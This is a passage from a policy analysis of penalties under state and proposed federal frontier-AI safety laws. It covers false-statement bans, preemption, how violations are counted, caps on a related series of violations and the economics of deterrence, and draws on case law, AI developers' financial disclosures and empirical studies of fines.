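SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The FRONTIER Act's ban, in section 4(e), applies only to the transparency report, and only if the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. The company whose employee pasted in old test scores would not violate the ban, even if it had no system for catching such errors. The bill copies California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the exception adds little, because a company can hardly be acting in good faith when it says something it knows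 is untrue.

The ban is broader than California's in that it does not require the error to be material, so a knowingly wrong release date would violate it.

Other clauses cover some false statements outside the transparency report. The registration penalty applies to false information whether or not the company knew it was false. A very large developer can owe a penalty for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report it gives the government after an independent assessment, and that clause does not mention knowledge either. If a company's framework describes a safeguard that the company does not use, the government can sue it for failing to comply with the framework, without proving that it lied.

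No clause clearly covers a false incident report. Suppose the example firm tells the Commerce Department that an escaped model reached one outside company, when it knows the model reached five. The firm has reported on time, and section 4(e) does not apply. The government could argue that the duty is to report the incident that actually happened, so the firm remains in violation until it files a true account. The firm would reply that Congress expressly banned falsehoods in only one document and so chose not to ban them in the others. The same doubt applies to false statements in the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

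The most likely substitute is the general federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An individual faces up to five years in prison. Under general sentencing law, a court can fine a company up to $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offense, whichever is greater. The criminal standard of proof makes the statute hard to use against anything short of a deliberate lie. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent, but it would struggle to show that a confidential report deceived consumers. A careless and badly wrong incident report might therefore go unpunished. Extending section 4(e) to every document that section 4 requires would close most of this gap, though careless companies would still escape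 liability because of the word "knowingly."

Proving what a company knew usually takes an insider, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. An employee could use the bill's public channel to report a safety incident, but not to flag a false transparency report. The June draft that preceded the bill included whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Because the bill requires proof of knowledge, dropping those protections makes the penalty for lying harder to collect, whatever its size.

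### Whether state penalties would survive the July bill

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosing catastrophic risk, undergoing outside audits or reporting incidents. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. States could no longer enforce their own penalties under such laws, but a state that had opted in could sue for the federal penalty instead.

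A state might try to save its own penalty by arguing that a duty identical to a federal one is not "new," a word the bill does not define. The summary counts against that reading, but a court could give more weight to the text. Congress could avoid the dispute by saying whether a state may punish a breach of the same duty.

The timing is a more serious problem. Section 9 has no start date, so it would take effect when the bill became law. Large developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to create the incident-reporting system. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own framework and incident rules, and the federal replacements would not yet apply. The ban on enforcement might also end a pending state suit over an earlier violation. Congress could solve both problems by delaying preemption until each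 federal duty begins and preserving claims over past conduct.

General laws would still apply, because section 9 preserves those that "do not target artificial intelligence developers." California could continue its suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It could no longer cite a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice, but it could probably cite a breach of the federal act, since California courts have accepted violations of other federal statutes for this purpose.

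### The other federal proposals

Several other proposals have circulated since June 2026, and they differ more sharply on state law than the July bill's narrow clause might suggest.

| Proposal | Stage | State frontier AI penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July | Displaced with no end date |
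| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September | State AI laws overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Displaced |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Summary released in November | Stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Stronger state laws stand |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate, December | Stronger state laws stand |

Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the draft set penalties of up to $1 million per day, so the July bill kept the basic amount. The draft would have preempted a wider range of laws than the July bill, but for a shorter time. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), it would have "federalized" the three states' frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the resulting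 federal standards. It would also have displaced other laws on model development, including AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data.

That breadth caused much of the opposition. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors then limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the federal bill covers. The advocacy group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because of that change, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. ARI still objected to displacing state safeguards.

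The size of the fines has attracted much less comment. One supporter's essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes the July bill as giving the government a clear view of AI companies, backed by a big stick. That description fits the penalty for a missing report, which can grow every day. It fits less well for a lie that the company corrects the same day, because the federal maximum would then be no higher than California's.

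In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies. This duty requires reasonable steps to prevent harm, so a company could breach it even if all its disclosures were accurate. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would preempt the same three state laws as the July bill. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim gives no penalty amounts and concentrates on the federal government's power to block a model. To use that power, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that owed it no deference. The draft would also let outside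 evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If so, even a large fine for a false disclosure would deter less, because evaluators would find fewer false disclosures.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

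Three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also published their plan for the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and the bill is now a discussion draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

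Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals' powers over AI models but give no penalty amounts, and the July figures may not have carried over. The proposals differ in how much they would need to rely on fines. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company caught lying in its application could lose far more from a refusal than from a $1 million penalty. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could compare a safety report with the test results behind it. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so the surviving state penalties would matter most during that period.

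A federal bill that preserved only "stronger" state laws would have to specify whether courts should compare the duties, the penalties or the whole statutes, because a state law can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. New York's $3 million cap for a repeat violation is higher than the July bill's maximum for one day but lower than its maximum for four days. SB 53 bans more kinds of false statement than the July bill, but it doesn't require developers to report a loss of control that injures nobody.

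It should also specify whether a company would owe federal penalties on top of state ones. A federal penalty at the July rate would add at least $1 million to the three states' combined maximum of $3 million for a first false report. Congress could let every government sue but tell federal courts to consider what the company had already paid for the same statement.

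## Counting violations

The most a company can owe depends on the number of violations as well as the cap:

maximum exposure = cap × number of violations

The number of violations can affect the maximum penalty more than the cap per violation does. Suppose the example firm releases a frontier model and publishes its transparency report 90 days late. With a cap of $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million if the missing report counts as one violation and $90 million if each day counts separately, as under the FRONTIER Act's daily clause. That is a 90-fold difference, compared with the tenfold difference made by California's cut in its cap from $10 million to $1 million.

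### What one violation could be

A statute can count violations by document, statement, day, model or person misled. Documents are the easiest to count because the law lists the ones it requires, but a report filed one day late then carries the same maximum penalty as one never filed. Counting days fixes this and gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to file. Counting models works well when one lapse affects several releases, though the parties may dispute whether an update is a new model. Counting statements raises the maximum when a company repeats a false claim. Counting people misled comes closest to measuring how far a falsehood spread, but a safety report on a public website has no fixed audience, and the readers who rely on it most may be a few dozen officials and researchers.

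These counts can differ widely even for a single false sentence. Suppose the example firm falsely states in its framework that an outside laboratory tests every model for biological-weapons risk before release. The firm repeats the sentence in three transparency reports, one for each of three models, and in a blog post. All five publications stay online for 90 days, and 200,000 people read the sentence.

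| Unit | Violations | Maximum at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| The false claim, however often repeated | 1 | $1 million |
| Model with a false report | 3 | $3 million |
| Publication containing the claim | 5 | $5 million |
| Publication per day online | 450 | $450 million |
| Person misled | 200,000 | $200 billion |

The last figure is four times the firm's annual revenue, and no court would impose it. California's clause, as Public.Law reproduces it, offers some help in choosing among the other four. Its singular nouns, "a compliant document," "a statement" and "an incident," suggest counting by document, statement and incident. On that reading, the five publications are five false statements, with a maximum penalty of $5 million. New York's maximum would be $13 million if "subsequent" means later in time, because the last four statements would each carry the $3 million cap.

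The fourth failure in California's clause, not complying with a framework, has no countable unit. If a developer promises monthly security tests and runs none for a year, the state could allege 12 violations and the developer could admit to only one.

Even a daily clause can leave the count of false statements uncertain. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only the three transparency reports, so the daily maximum would be $270 million rather than $450 million. The firm would also argue that it "made" each statement only once, on the day of publication. The government could respond that the ban also forbids knowingly conveying a false impression, which the firm arguably does for as long as the report stays online. New York General Business Law's *Violations and remedies*, which applies to social media companies' terms of service, avoids this argument. It sets a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation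 per day and expressly counts each day on which a company materially omits or misrepresents required information.

### How courts count when the statute is silent

California's courts have spent decades deciding how to count violations under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI. Section 17206 of the California Business and Professions Code, *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter* (2026), allows a penalty of up to $2,500 "for each violation" but doesn't define a violation. The state's False Advertising Law has a matching penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal reviewed the earlier cases and upheld about $302 million in penalties under the two laws.

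The oldest of those cases, *Olson* (1979), concerned a real estate agent who placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers eight times. Prosecutors wanted to count every copy in circulation. The court refused, because counting copies of the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law, which would have violated due process. It also rejected a limit of one violation per edition. It held that each publication was at least one violation, plus another for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. The court reasoned that this number would be reasonably related to what the advertiser gained or stood to gain.

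Later courts allowed larger counts when the advertiser had chosen its audience. In *Morse* (1993), a lawyer mailed misleading offers to homeowners, and the court counted every letter without asking who had opened it. In *JTH Tax* (2013), the trial court counted a percentage of the total circulation of a tax preparer's television and newspaper advertisements. The appeals court accepted that estimate without requiring the state to prove how many people had seen the advertisements, because too heavy a burden of proof would make the penalty useless.

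Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon sold surgical mesh for pelvic conditions with instructions and marketing that understated or omitted serious risks, including chronic pain. The trial court counted each deceptive set of instructions and each marketing communication. According to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, it found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. Most of the items it counted violated both laws. The court set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $343,993,750.

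Ethicon wanted the court to count days instead, or to base the count on how many patients needed another operation. The misconduct lasted 17 years, or about 6,200 days, so one violation a day under each law, at the same $1,250, would have come to about $15.5 million. A daily count favors a company that sends out thousands of misleading documents, but it is the harshest realistic count for a company that leaves out a single report. The California Court of Appeal kept the count by communication because Ethicon had aimed its materials at defined groups, mainly doctors and prospective patients, and each communication was an opportunity for gain.

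The appeals court removed 33,565 violations for sales visits, meals with doctors and health fairs, because the state had shown how Ethicon trained its sales staff but not what anyone actually said. That left 241,630 violations and a penalty of $302,037,500. The court accepted the state accountant's estimate of the number of printed brochures, which was based partly on one salesperson's ordering history, because Ethicon had no records that would have given a better one. It also rejected the company's objections about fair notice and excessive fines. The penalty became final in February 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* reports.

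The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief that, where advertising is a continuing process, courts should count the consumers a company advertised to, not the communications it sent them. A doctor who received ten brochures would count once. This argument has some force when the tenth brochure causes no further deception. But a company would pay nothing extra for repeating a claim to the same audience after learning it was false.

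A transparency report on a public website looks more like *Olson*'s newspaper advertisement than *Morse*'s letters. A court applying SB 53 would probably treat the report as one violation instead of counting one for each reader, especially since each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The older Unfair Competition Law could still produce the larger penalty. If the example firm emailed a false safety summary to 40,000 business customers, a court following *Morse* could find 40,000 violations of that law, with a maximum penalty of $100 million. Under SB 53, the same email might count as one false statement, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

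### Caps on a related series

Congress has used a different method for defective cars and consumer products, counting each unit sold as a violation and capping the total penalty for a "related series" of violations. The federal regulation *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (eCFR, 2026) sets the main vehicle penalty at up to $27,874 for each vehicle, or for each failure to do something the law requires, and up to $139,356,994 for a related series. A manufacturer reaches the series cap at about 5,000 vehicles, and additional defective vehicles in the same series don't raise its maximum penalty.

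The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) sets the maximum penalty at $120,000 per violation and $17,150,000 for a related series of violations. At the maximum penalty per violation, about 143 products are enough to reach the series cap. These amounts took effect in January 2022, and the next five-yearly revision was due on December 1, 2026.

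A company that learns of a dangerous defect must tell CPSC immediately. In January 2023, CPSC announced that Peloton would pay about $19.1 million for reporting late that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people, pets and objects under the back of the machine, and for distributing treadmills after the recall. The recall covered about 125,000 machines. Counting each machine as a violation, at the earlier maximum of $110,000, would have allowed a penalty of nearly $14 billion, but the cap on a related series of violations was then $16,025,000. The settlement could exceed that cap because selling recalled machines is a different violation from reporting late.

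Other companies have paid similar amounts. Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance* counts at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023 for failing to report immediately. With several penalties so close to the cap for a related series of violations, the cap may be holding down fines in the worst cases. Senator Peter Welch proposed abolishing it in August 2026, in the U.S. Senate's *CAP Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also raise the maximum for a single violation from the statute's base amount of $100,000 to $250,000, according to the Office of Senator Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026).

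For AI disclosures, a series cap would keep a daily penalty from growing out of proportion to the lapse. But once the company reached the cap, further days of violation would add nothing to the penalty. California Financial Code section 5310 limits the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day or $5 million in total, whichever is less. Under that rule, the example firm would reach the limit on the fifth day and owe nothing more for the other 85. If the violation produced a gain or loss, the section permits a larger penalty, up to that amount.

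A drafter would also need to define "related." If the example firm's skipped evaluation and false report belong to one series, and the skipped evaluation alone reaches the cap, the firm faces no further penalty for the false report. Limiting each series to repeated violations of the same duty would avoid this.

A second problem with the vehicle rules is that, on their face, they penalize certified lies less than withheld information. A company that withholds required information can owe $27,874 a day, up to the $139 million series cap. A company that knowingly and willfully submits materially false information after certifying it as accurate can owe $6,823 a day, up to $1,364,624, about one hundredth of the cap for withholding. The government might argue that a false report is also a failure to provide a true one. A disclosure statute with separate caps should penalize a false report at least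 as heavily as a missing one.

### What a drafter has to settle

A daily clause needs a first day and a last day. For a transparency report, the natural first day is the model's release date, but the last day is harder to define. Suppose the example firm publishes its report after 90 days but omits the results of a weapons assessment, perhaps because of an editing mistake, and the attorney general notices a year later. If only a fully compliant report stops the count, the firm has accumulated 455 violations and faces a maximum penalty of $455 million. The clause could instead end the count for a missing report when the firm publishes a substantially complete one, and start a new count for the omission when the firm learns of it.

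Similarly, neither New York's registration penalty nor the matching one in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* specifies whether the daily count for false information begins when the company files the information or when it discovers the error.

Some violations have no obvious last day. A developer that promised to evaluate a model before release, and didn't, can no longer keep that promise once the model is out. The developer would argue that the violation ended on release day, making the maximum penalty $1 million, while the government would argue that it continues until the developer runs the evaluation or withdraws the model. A drafter who wants the developer to run the evaluation late should expressly adopt the government's reading, because under the other one the developer would avoid no further penalty by running it.

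One omission can also break several duties. If the example firm's framework promises a transparency report with every release, a missing report violates both the publication duty and the framework. If the firm's website says it follows its framework, the firm has arguably made a false statement too. Counting three violations a day for 90 days would raise the maximum from $90 million to $270 million. The vehicle theft rules in the eCFR are a useful model because they count the failure of several parts of one car to meet a standard as a single violation. An AI statute could similarly count several items missing from one report as one violation, and count a missing report only once when it also breaches the framework. False statements should remain separate violations, because the company has done more than fail to publish.

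A court that counts violations by document can still take delay into account. California's antitrust law has the same $1 million maximum as SB 53, but section 16755.1 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the court to consider how long the misconduct lasted and how many violations there were. With that instruction, a judge could treat each late report as a single violation and order $50,000 for one that was three days late and $800,000 for one that was 90 days late.

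A statute that raises the cap for repeat violations should define "subsequent." Other statutes are clearer. California Business and Professions Code section 6153, a criminal provision, reserves its heavier sentence for a "second or subsequent conviction," so an earlier offense that never led to a conviction doesn't count. New York General Business Law § 645 (2021) allows a penalty of $100 for the first violation and $200 for "each violation thereafter," up to $1,000 in total. It appears to let a court apply both rates in one case, which would support the attorney general's likely reading of the RAISE Act. A fair middle course would apply the higher cap to any violation after the state has notified the company in writing of an earlier one. The company would have had a warning, and the state would not have to wait years for a judgment.

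The definition matters more if the statute also counts days. Combining New York's two caps with a daily clause could make the second day of a missing report a "subsequent" violation. The maximum for 90 days would then be $268 million, even for a company that had never broken the law.

Finally, the drafter must decide whether several governments may collect for the same failure, since one false report can violate all three state laws. The mesh litigation shows that governments can collect separately. Ethicon settled similar allegations with officials from 42 other jurisdictions shortly before the California trial court ruled, and California still collected its $302 million. JURIST's *California court ruled against Johnson & Johnson in pelvic mesh case* (2020) puts the multistate settlement at $117 million.

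But California's court was counting materials that Ethicon sent into California, so each state could claim to be penalizing different brochures. A transparency report appears once, on one website, so three states would be penalizing the same publication. A state could also add its own penalty to a federal one if the developer chose to follow a designated federal incident-reporting standard and then broke it. The U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER Act bars new state suits only while a federal suit is pending. Read literally, the bill would let a state that had not yet sued bring a suit after the federal government had won, though the company would argue that the first judgment settled the matter.

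A credit clause could require the court to subtract from the penalty whatever the company had already paid another government for the same document or statement. With caps of $1 million, a full credit would do more harm than good. Once one state collected the maximum, the others could collect nothing, and even $3 million from three states is only 1.5 percent of the example firm's $200 million gain. The case for a credit is much stronger when penalties are $1 million a day, because three states could seek a combined $270 million for one report published 90 days late.

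## How large a fine has to be to deter

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) introduced the model economists use to work out how large a fine must be to outweigh a gain like the example firm's $200 million. In the model, a would-be offender compares the gain from an offense with the expected penalty, and commits the offense if the gain is larger. The model probably fits a company choosing a release date better than it fits most criminals, because the company has finance staff who can calculate both amounts.

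### The gain divided by the chance of paying

Call the firm's gain from a violation B and the fine F. Let p be the probability that the state discovers the violation and makes the firm pay. The firm keeps the gain whether or not it pays, and on average it pays p × F, so the violation is worth B − p × F. A firm that cares only about money has no reason to break the law when that amount is zero or less:

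p × F ≥ B, or equivalently F ≥ B ÷ p

If the example firm gains $200 million and has a 25 percent chance of paying, the fine must be at least $800 million to deter it, or about six days of its revenue. Under California's $1 million cap, equal to about ten and a half minutes of revenue, the firm would pay an average of $250,000 for one violation and keep $199.75 million. Better detection alone could not deter the firm, because it would still keep $199 million if it were certain to pay. Under a daily clause with the same cap, like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, the violation would have to last 800 days before the maximum fine reached $800 million.

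The fine needed changes quickly with both numbers:

| Gain from the violation | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5 million | $2 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $20 million | $200 million | $80 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| $200 million | $2 billion | $800 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

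The probability that a company pays a fine, p, is easy to overestimate because several things have to happen first. If the state has a 60 percent chance of discovering a false report, the attorney general sues in 70 percent of the cases discovered, and the state wins 60 percent of its suits, then p is only about 25 percent. The size of the fine, F, is also easy to overestimate. The firm should care about the amount a court would probably order, which for most violations is less than the cap.

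Delay weakens the fine further. If the firm can earn 10 percent a year on its money and pays three years after the violation, the $800 million fine has to rise to about $1.06 billion to have the same effect.

The formula also shows that setting the same cap for every failure can make lying cheaper than silence. Suppose the example firm wants to hide a bad result from a biological-weapons test. It can publish a false transparency report or none at all. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so suppose the firm would have a 90 percent chance of being fined for a missing report, compared with 25 percent for a false one. If a court would order $1 million in either case, the average fine would be $900,000 for a missing report and $250,000 for a false one. On these figures, the fine for a false report would have to be 3.6 times the fine for a missing one just to remove the advantage of lying.

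### When $1 million is enough

In the formula, the fine has to match the gain from the violation, and the firm's revenue doesn't appear. A fixed fine can therefore deter a company with billions in revenue, as long as the fine matches that gain.

Suppose one of the internal-use risk summaries that large developers send to California costs the example firm $500,000 in staff time and has no effect on any release date. A $1 million fine makes not filing unprofitable if p is above one half, however large the firm's revenue. The office that expects the summary should notice when it doesn't arrive, so a p above one half is plausible if the attorney general is willing to sue over missing paperwork. But the court would also have to order a fine near the cap. If it typically ordered $600,000, p would have to exceed 83 percent.

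The cost of complying with a disclosure duty depends on what the firm has to disclose. Writing a transparency report may cost a few hundred thousand dollars. But if an honest report would reveal that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the firm's framework forbids releasing such a model without four more weeks of work, reporting honestly would cost the firm $200 million. A $1 million cap on fines may therefore be enough to deter violations for most filings, but not for the few that matter most.

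The model leaves out the incentives and motives of individual managers. An executive who skips an evaluation may earn a bonus for launching on time, while the shareholders pay the fine years later. Even an $800 million fine may be too small to deter that executive, unless the board makes the people responsible pay part of it. Other managers may obey the law simply because it is the law, and any fine would be enough for them. A legislature can't tell in advance which kind of manager it will face, which is a reason to set the maximum fine with the first kind in mind.

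### Harm as the rival measure

Economists often recommend a fine of h ÷ p, where h is the harm a violation does and p is the probability that the violator is caught. The violator then pays for the harm on average, so a company will break the rule only when it gains more than everyone else loses. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) surveys the research on how to adjust a sanction when the government catches only some violators.

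For some disclosure failures, this is the right result. Suppose finishing a report on time would cost the example firm $500,000 in overtime, and filing it three days late would do the public $50,000 worth of harm. At p = 90 percent, the harm-based fine is about $56,000. The firm files late and pays the fine, and society is $450,000 better off than if the firm had rushed. A fine based on the firm's gain would have led it to spend $500,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm.

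The argument fails for a lie about a weapons test. A legislature that bans such lies does not want to allow the especially profitable ones. The harm is also hard to measure reliably, because most of it is a risk that may never materialize. If skipping the outside evaluation adds one chance in 1,000 of a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million and the fine at p = 25 percent is $40 million, which the firm would gladly pay. If the added chance is one in 20, the expected harm is $500 million and the fine is $2 billion, which would easily deter the firm. Nobody knows how to choose between those two probabilities, but a court would have to, based on evidence from paid experts. The firm's gain, by contrast, is at least partly recorded in its launch plans and sales forecasts, and the Environmental Protection Agency already has a standard method for estimating what polluters gain.

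But fines based on gain also have a weakness. Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, point out that a court's small mistake about the gain can have large consequences. Suppose a violation brings a firm $200 million and does $2 billion of harm, and the firm is certain to pay. If the court underestimates the gain by 10 percent, it sets the fine at $180 million. The firm then gains $20 million by violating the law, and the public loses $2 billion. If the court instead bases the fine on harm and underestimates it by 10 percent, the fine is $1.8 billion, which still deters the firm.

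A practical way to set the fine for a deliberate lie is to estimate what the company gained and add a generous margin. Overestimating the gain does little damage, because a company can avoid the fine completely by telling the truth. The margin is much riskier for breaches of a safety framework, because a very large fine would give companies more reason to promise little. Fines for small, honest breaches and for late filings are better based on harm.

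### What the leading developers earn and spend

The example firm's finances are close to those of real companies. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the third-quarter figures from the company's amended prospectus. Revenue was $16.956 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

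Computing power is the largest expense. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent $5.6 billion of that $8.945 billion in the second quarter (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts alone. It has also committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

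OpenAI is privately held, so its figures come from leaks and are less reliable. Its annualized revenue was reportedly about $50 billion at the end of November, and it reportedly expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026). Annualized revenue projects a recent period's revenue over 12 months, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The company has $750 billion in computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

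| | Revenue | Spending or cash used | Time to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example firm | $50 billion a year | $40 billion a year on AI | About 10.5 minutes |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in the third quarter | $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the quarter | About 8 minutes |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion annualized | $45 billion in cash expected in 2026 | About 10.5 minutes |

These totals do not separate the cost of training models from the cost of running them for customers. A legislature that wanted to base a fine on training costs, as SB 1047 would have done, might first have to require companies to report them. Google and Meta also build frontier models, but they earn most of their revenue from advertising, so total revenue is a poor guide to what either would gain from an early release.

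Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of whether $200 million is a realistic gain from releasing a model four weeks sooner. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay had pushed all of that growth back by four weeks, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.6 billion lower. At the 15 percent adjusted operating margin Nolan reports, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, the lost profit would have been about $250 million. This estimate may be too high, because one delayed model would not hold back all of a company's growth. But each extra dollar of sales may bring in more than 15 cents of profit when the company has already paid for its computers.

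Other evidence also suggests that time is worth a great deal to these companies. Anthropic said in the prospectus that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, yet it bought $5.0 billion of it. In November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about 20 percent below its internal expectations, a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month, partly because customers disliked its new model. The $200 million assumed for the example firm is not extravagant.

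These companies could also pay the fine that the formula requires. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. An $800 million fine would be less than 1 percent of either sum. It would ruin a developer that had just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, but that developer would gain much less from an early release, so a fine based on that gain would be smaller too.

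### What studies of real fines have found

A small fine can increase the behavior it is supposed to prevent. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the parents who arrived late to collect their children. Then six centers, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of the 17th week.

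| Late parents per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centers without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Lateness doubled in the centers with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and the fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. Before the fine, some may have feared that the center would expel their child. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so half an hour of extra care at the center cost about as much as half an hour of babysitting. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a replication project by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes the idea as the fine turning extra care into a commodity.

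A $1 million cap could have a similar effect on AI developers. Before SB 53, a company that broke its published safety framework didn't know what the consequences would be. The act put a low price on the breach. The comparison has limits, because the parents were sure that the staff would notice them, the offense was mild, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. Developers also know that they can face more than the capped fine, since California sued OpenAI under older and broader laws. A drafter can make this clearer by stating in the penalty clause that the fine is in addition to any other remedy.

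Fines worked much better on American paper mills. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) used federal records to follow 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. State agencies or regional EPA offices enforced limits on these discharges in 23 jurisdictions. Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation changed after a fine, controlling for factors such as inspections, plant size and regulators' tendency to target the worst plants.

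One additional fine reduced violations statewide by about 64 percent in the following year and about 27 percent the year after. Mills that were not fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that was, probably because the fine raised every mill's estimate of p. Regulators punished few of the violations they detected, so an actual fine gave mills new information. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

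The size of the fine mattered too, but less. A fine 1 percent larger reduced the chance of a violation by about 0.11 percent. If that relationship held for big changes, which the study can't establish, doubling every fine would reduce violations by only about 7 percent. This suggests that a first penalty under the AI laws, even a modest one, could influence developers more than a higher but unused cap. The few large frontier developers would each closely study a penalty against another. Conversely, mills that saw violations go unpunished had reason to lower their estimate of p. Developers may now have the same reason, since SB 53 has gone 11 months without a public penalty despite two public accusations against OpenAI.

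But the mills reported their own violations to the regulator each month, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they were underreporting. They note that intentional misreporting carried large criminal penalties, including jail for the employees responsible. They studied civil fines for pollution and excluded fines for paperwork and reporting errors. Those fines therefore worked in a system where a much heavier threat protected honest reporting, whereas under the AI laws the civil penalty itself has to make developers report honestly. The study therefore supports regular fines for late or missing reports more strongly than it supports small fines for lying.

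### Costs beyond the fine

A company caught lying about safety would lose more than the fine. Shimshack and Ward make the same point about mills, for which the true cost of a fine could include bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator. If L is everything else the company loses when the truth comes out, and C is whatever the violation costs it even if the truth never does, the condition for deterrence becomes

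p × (F + L) + C ≥ B

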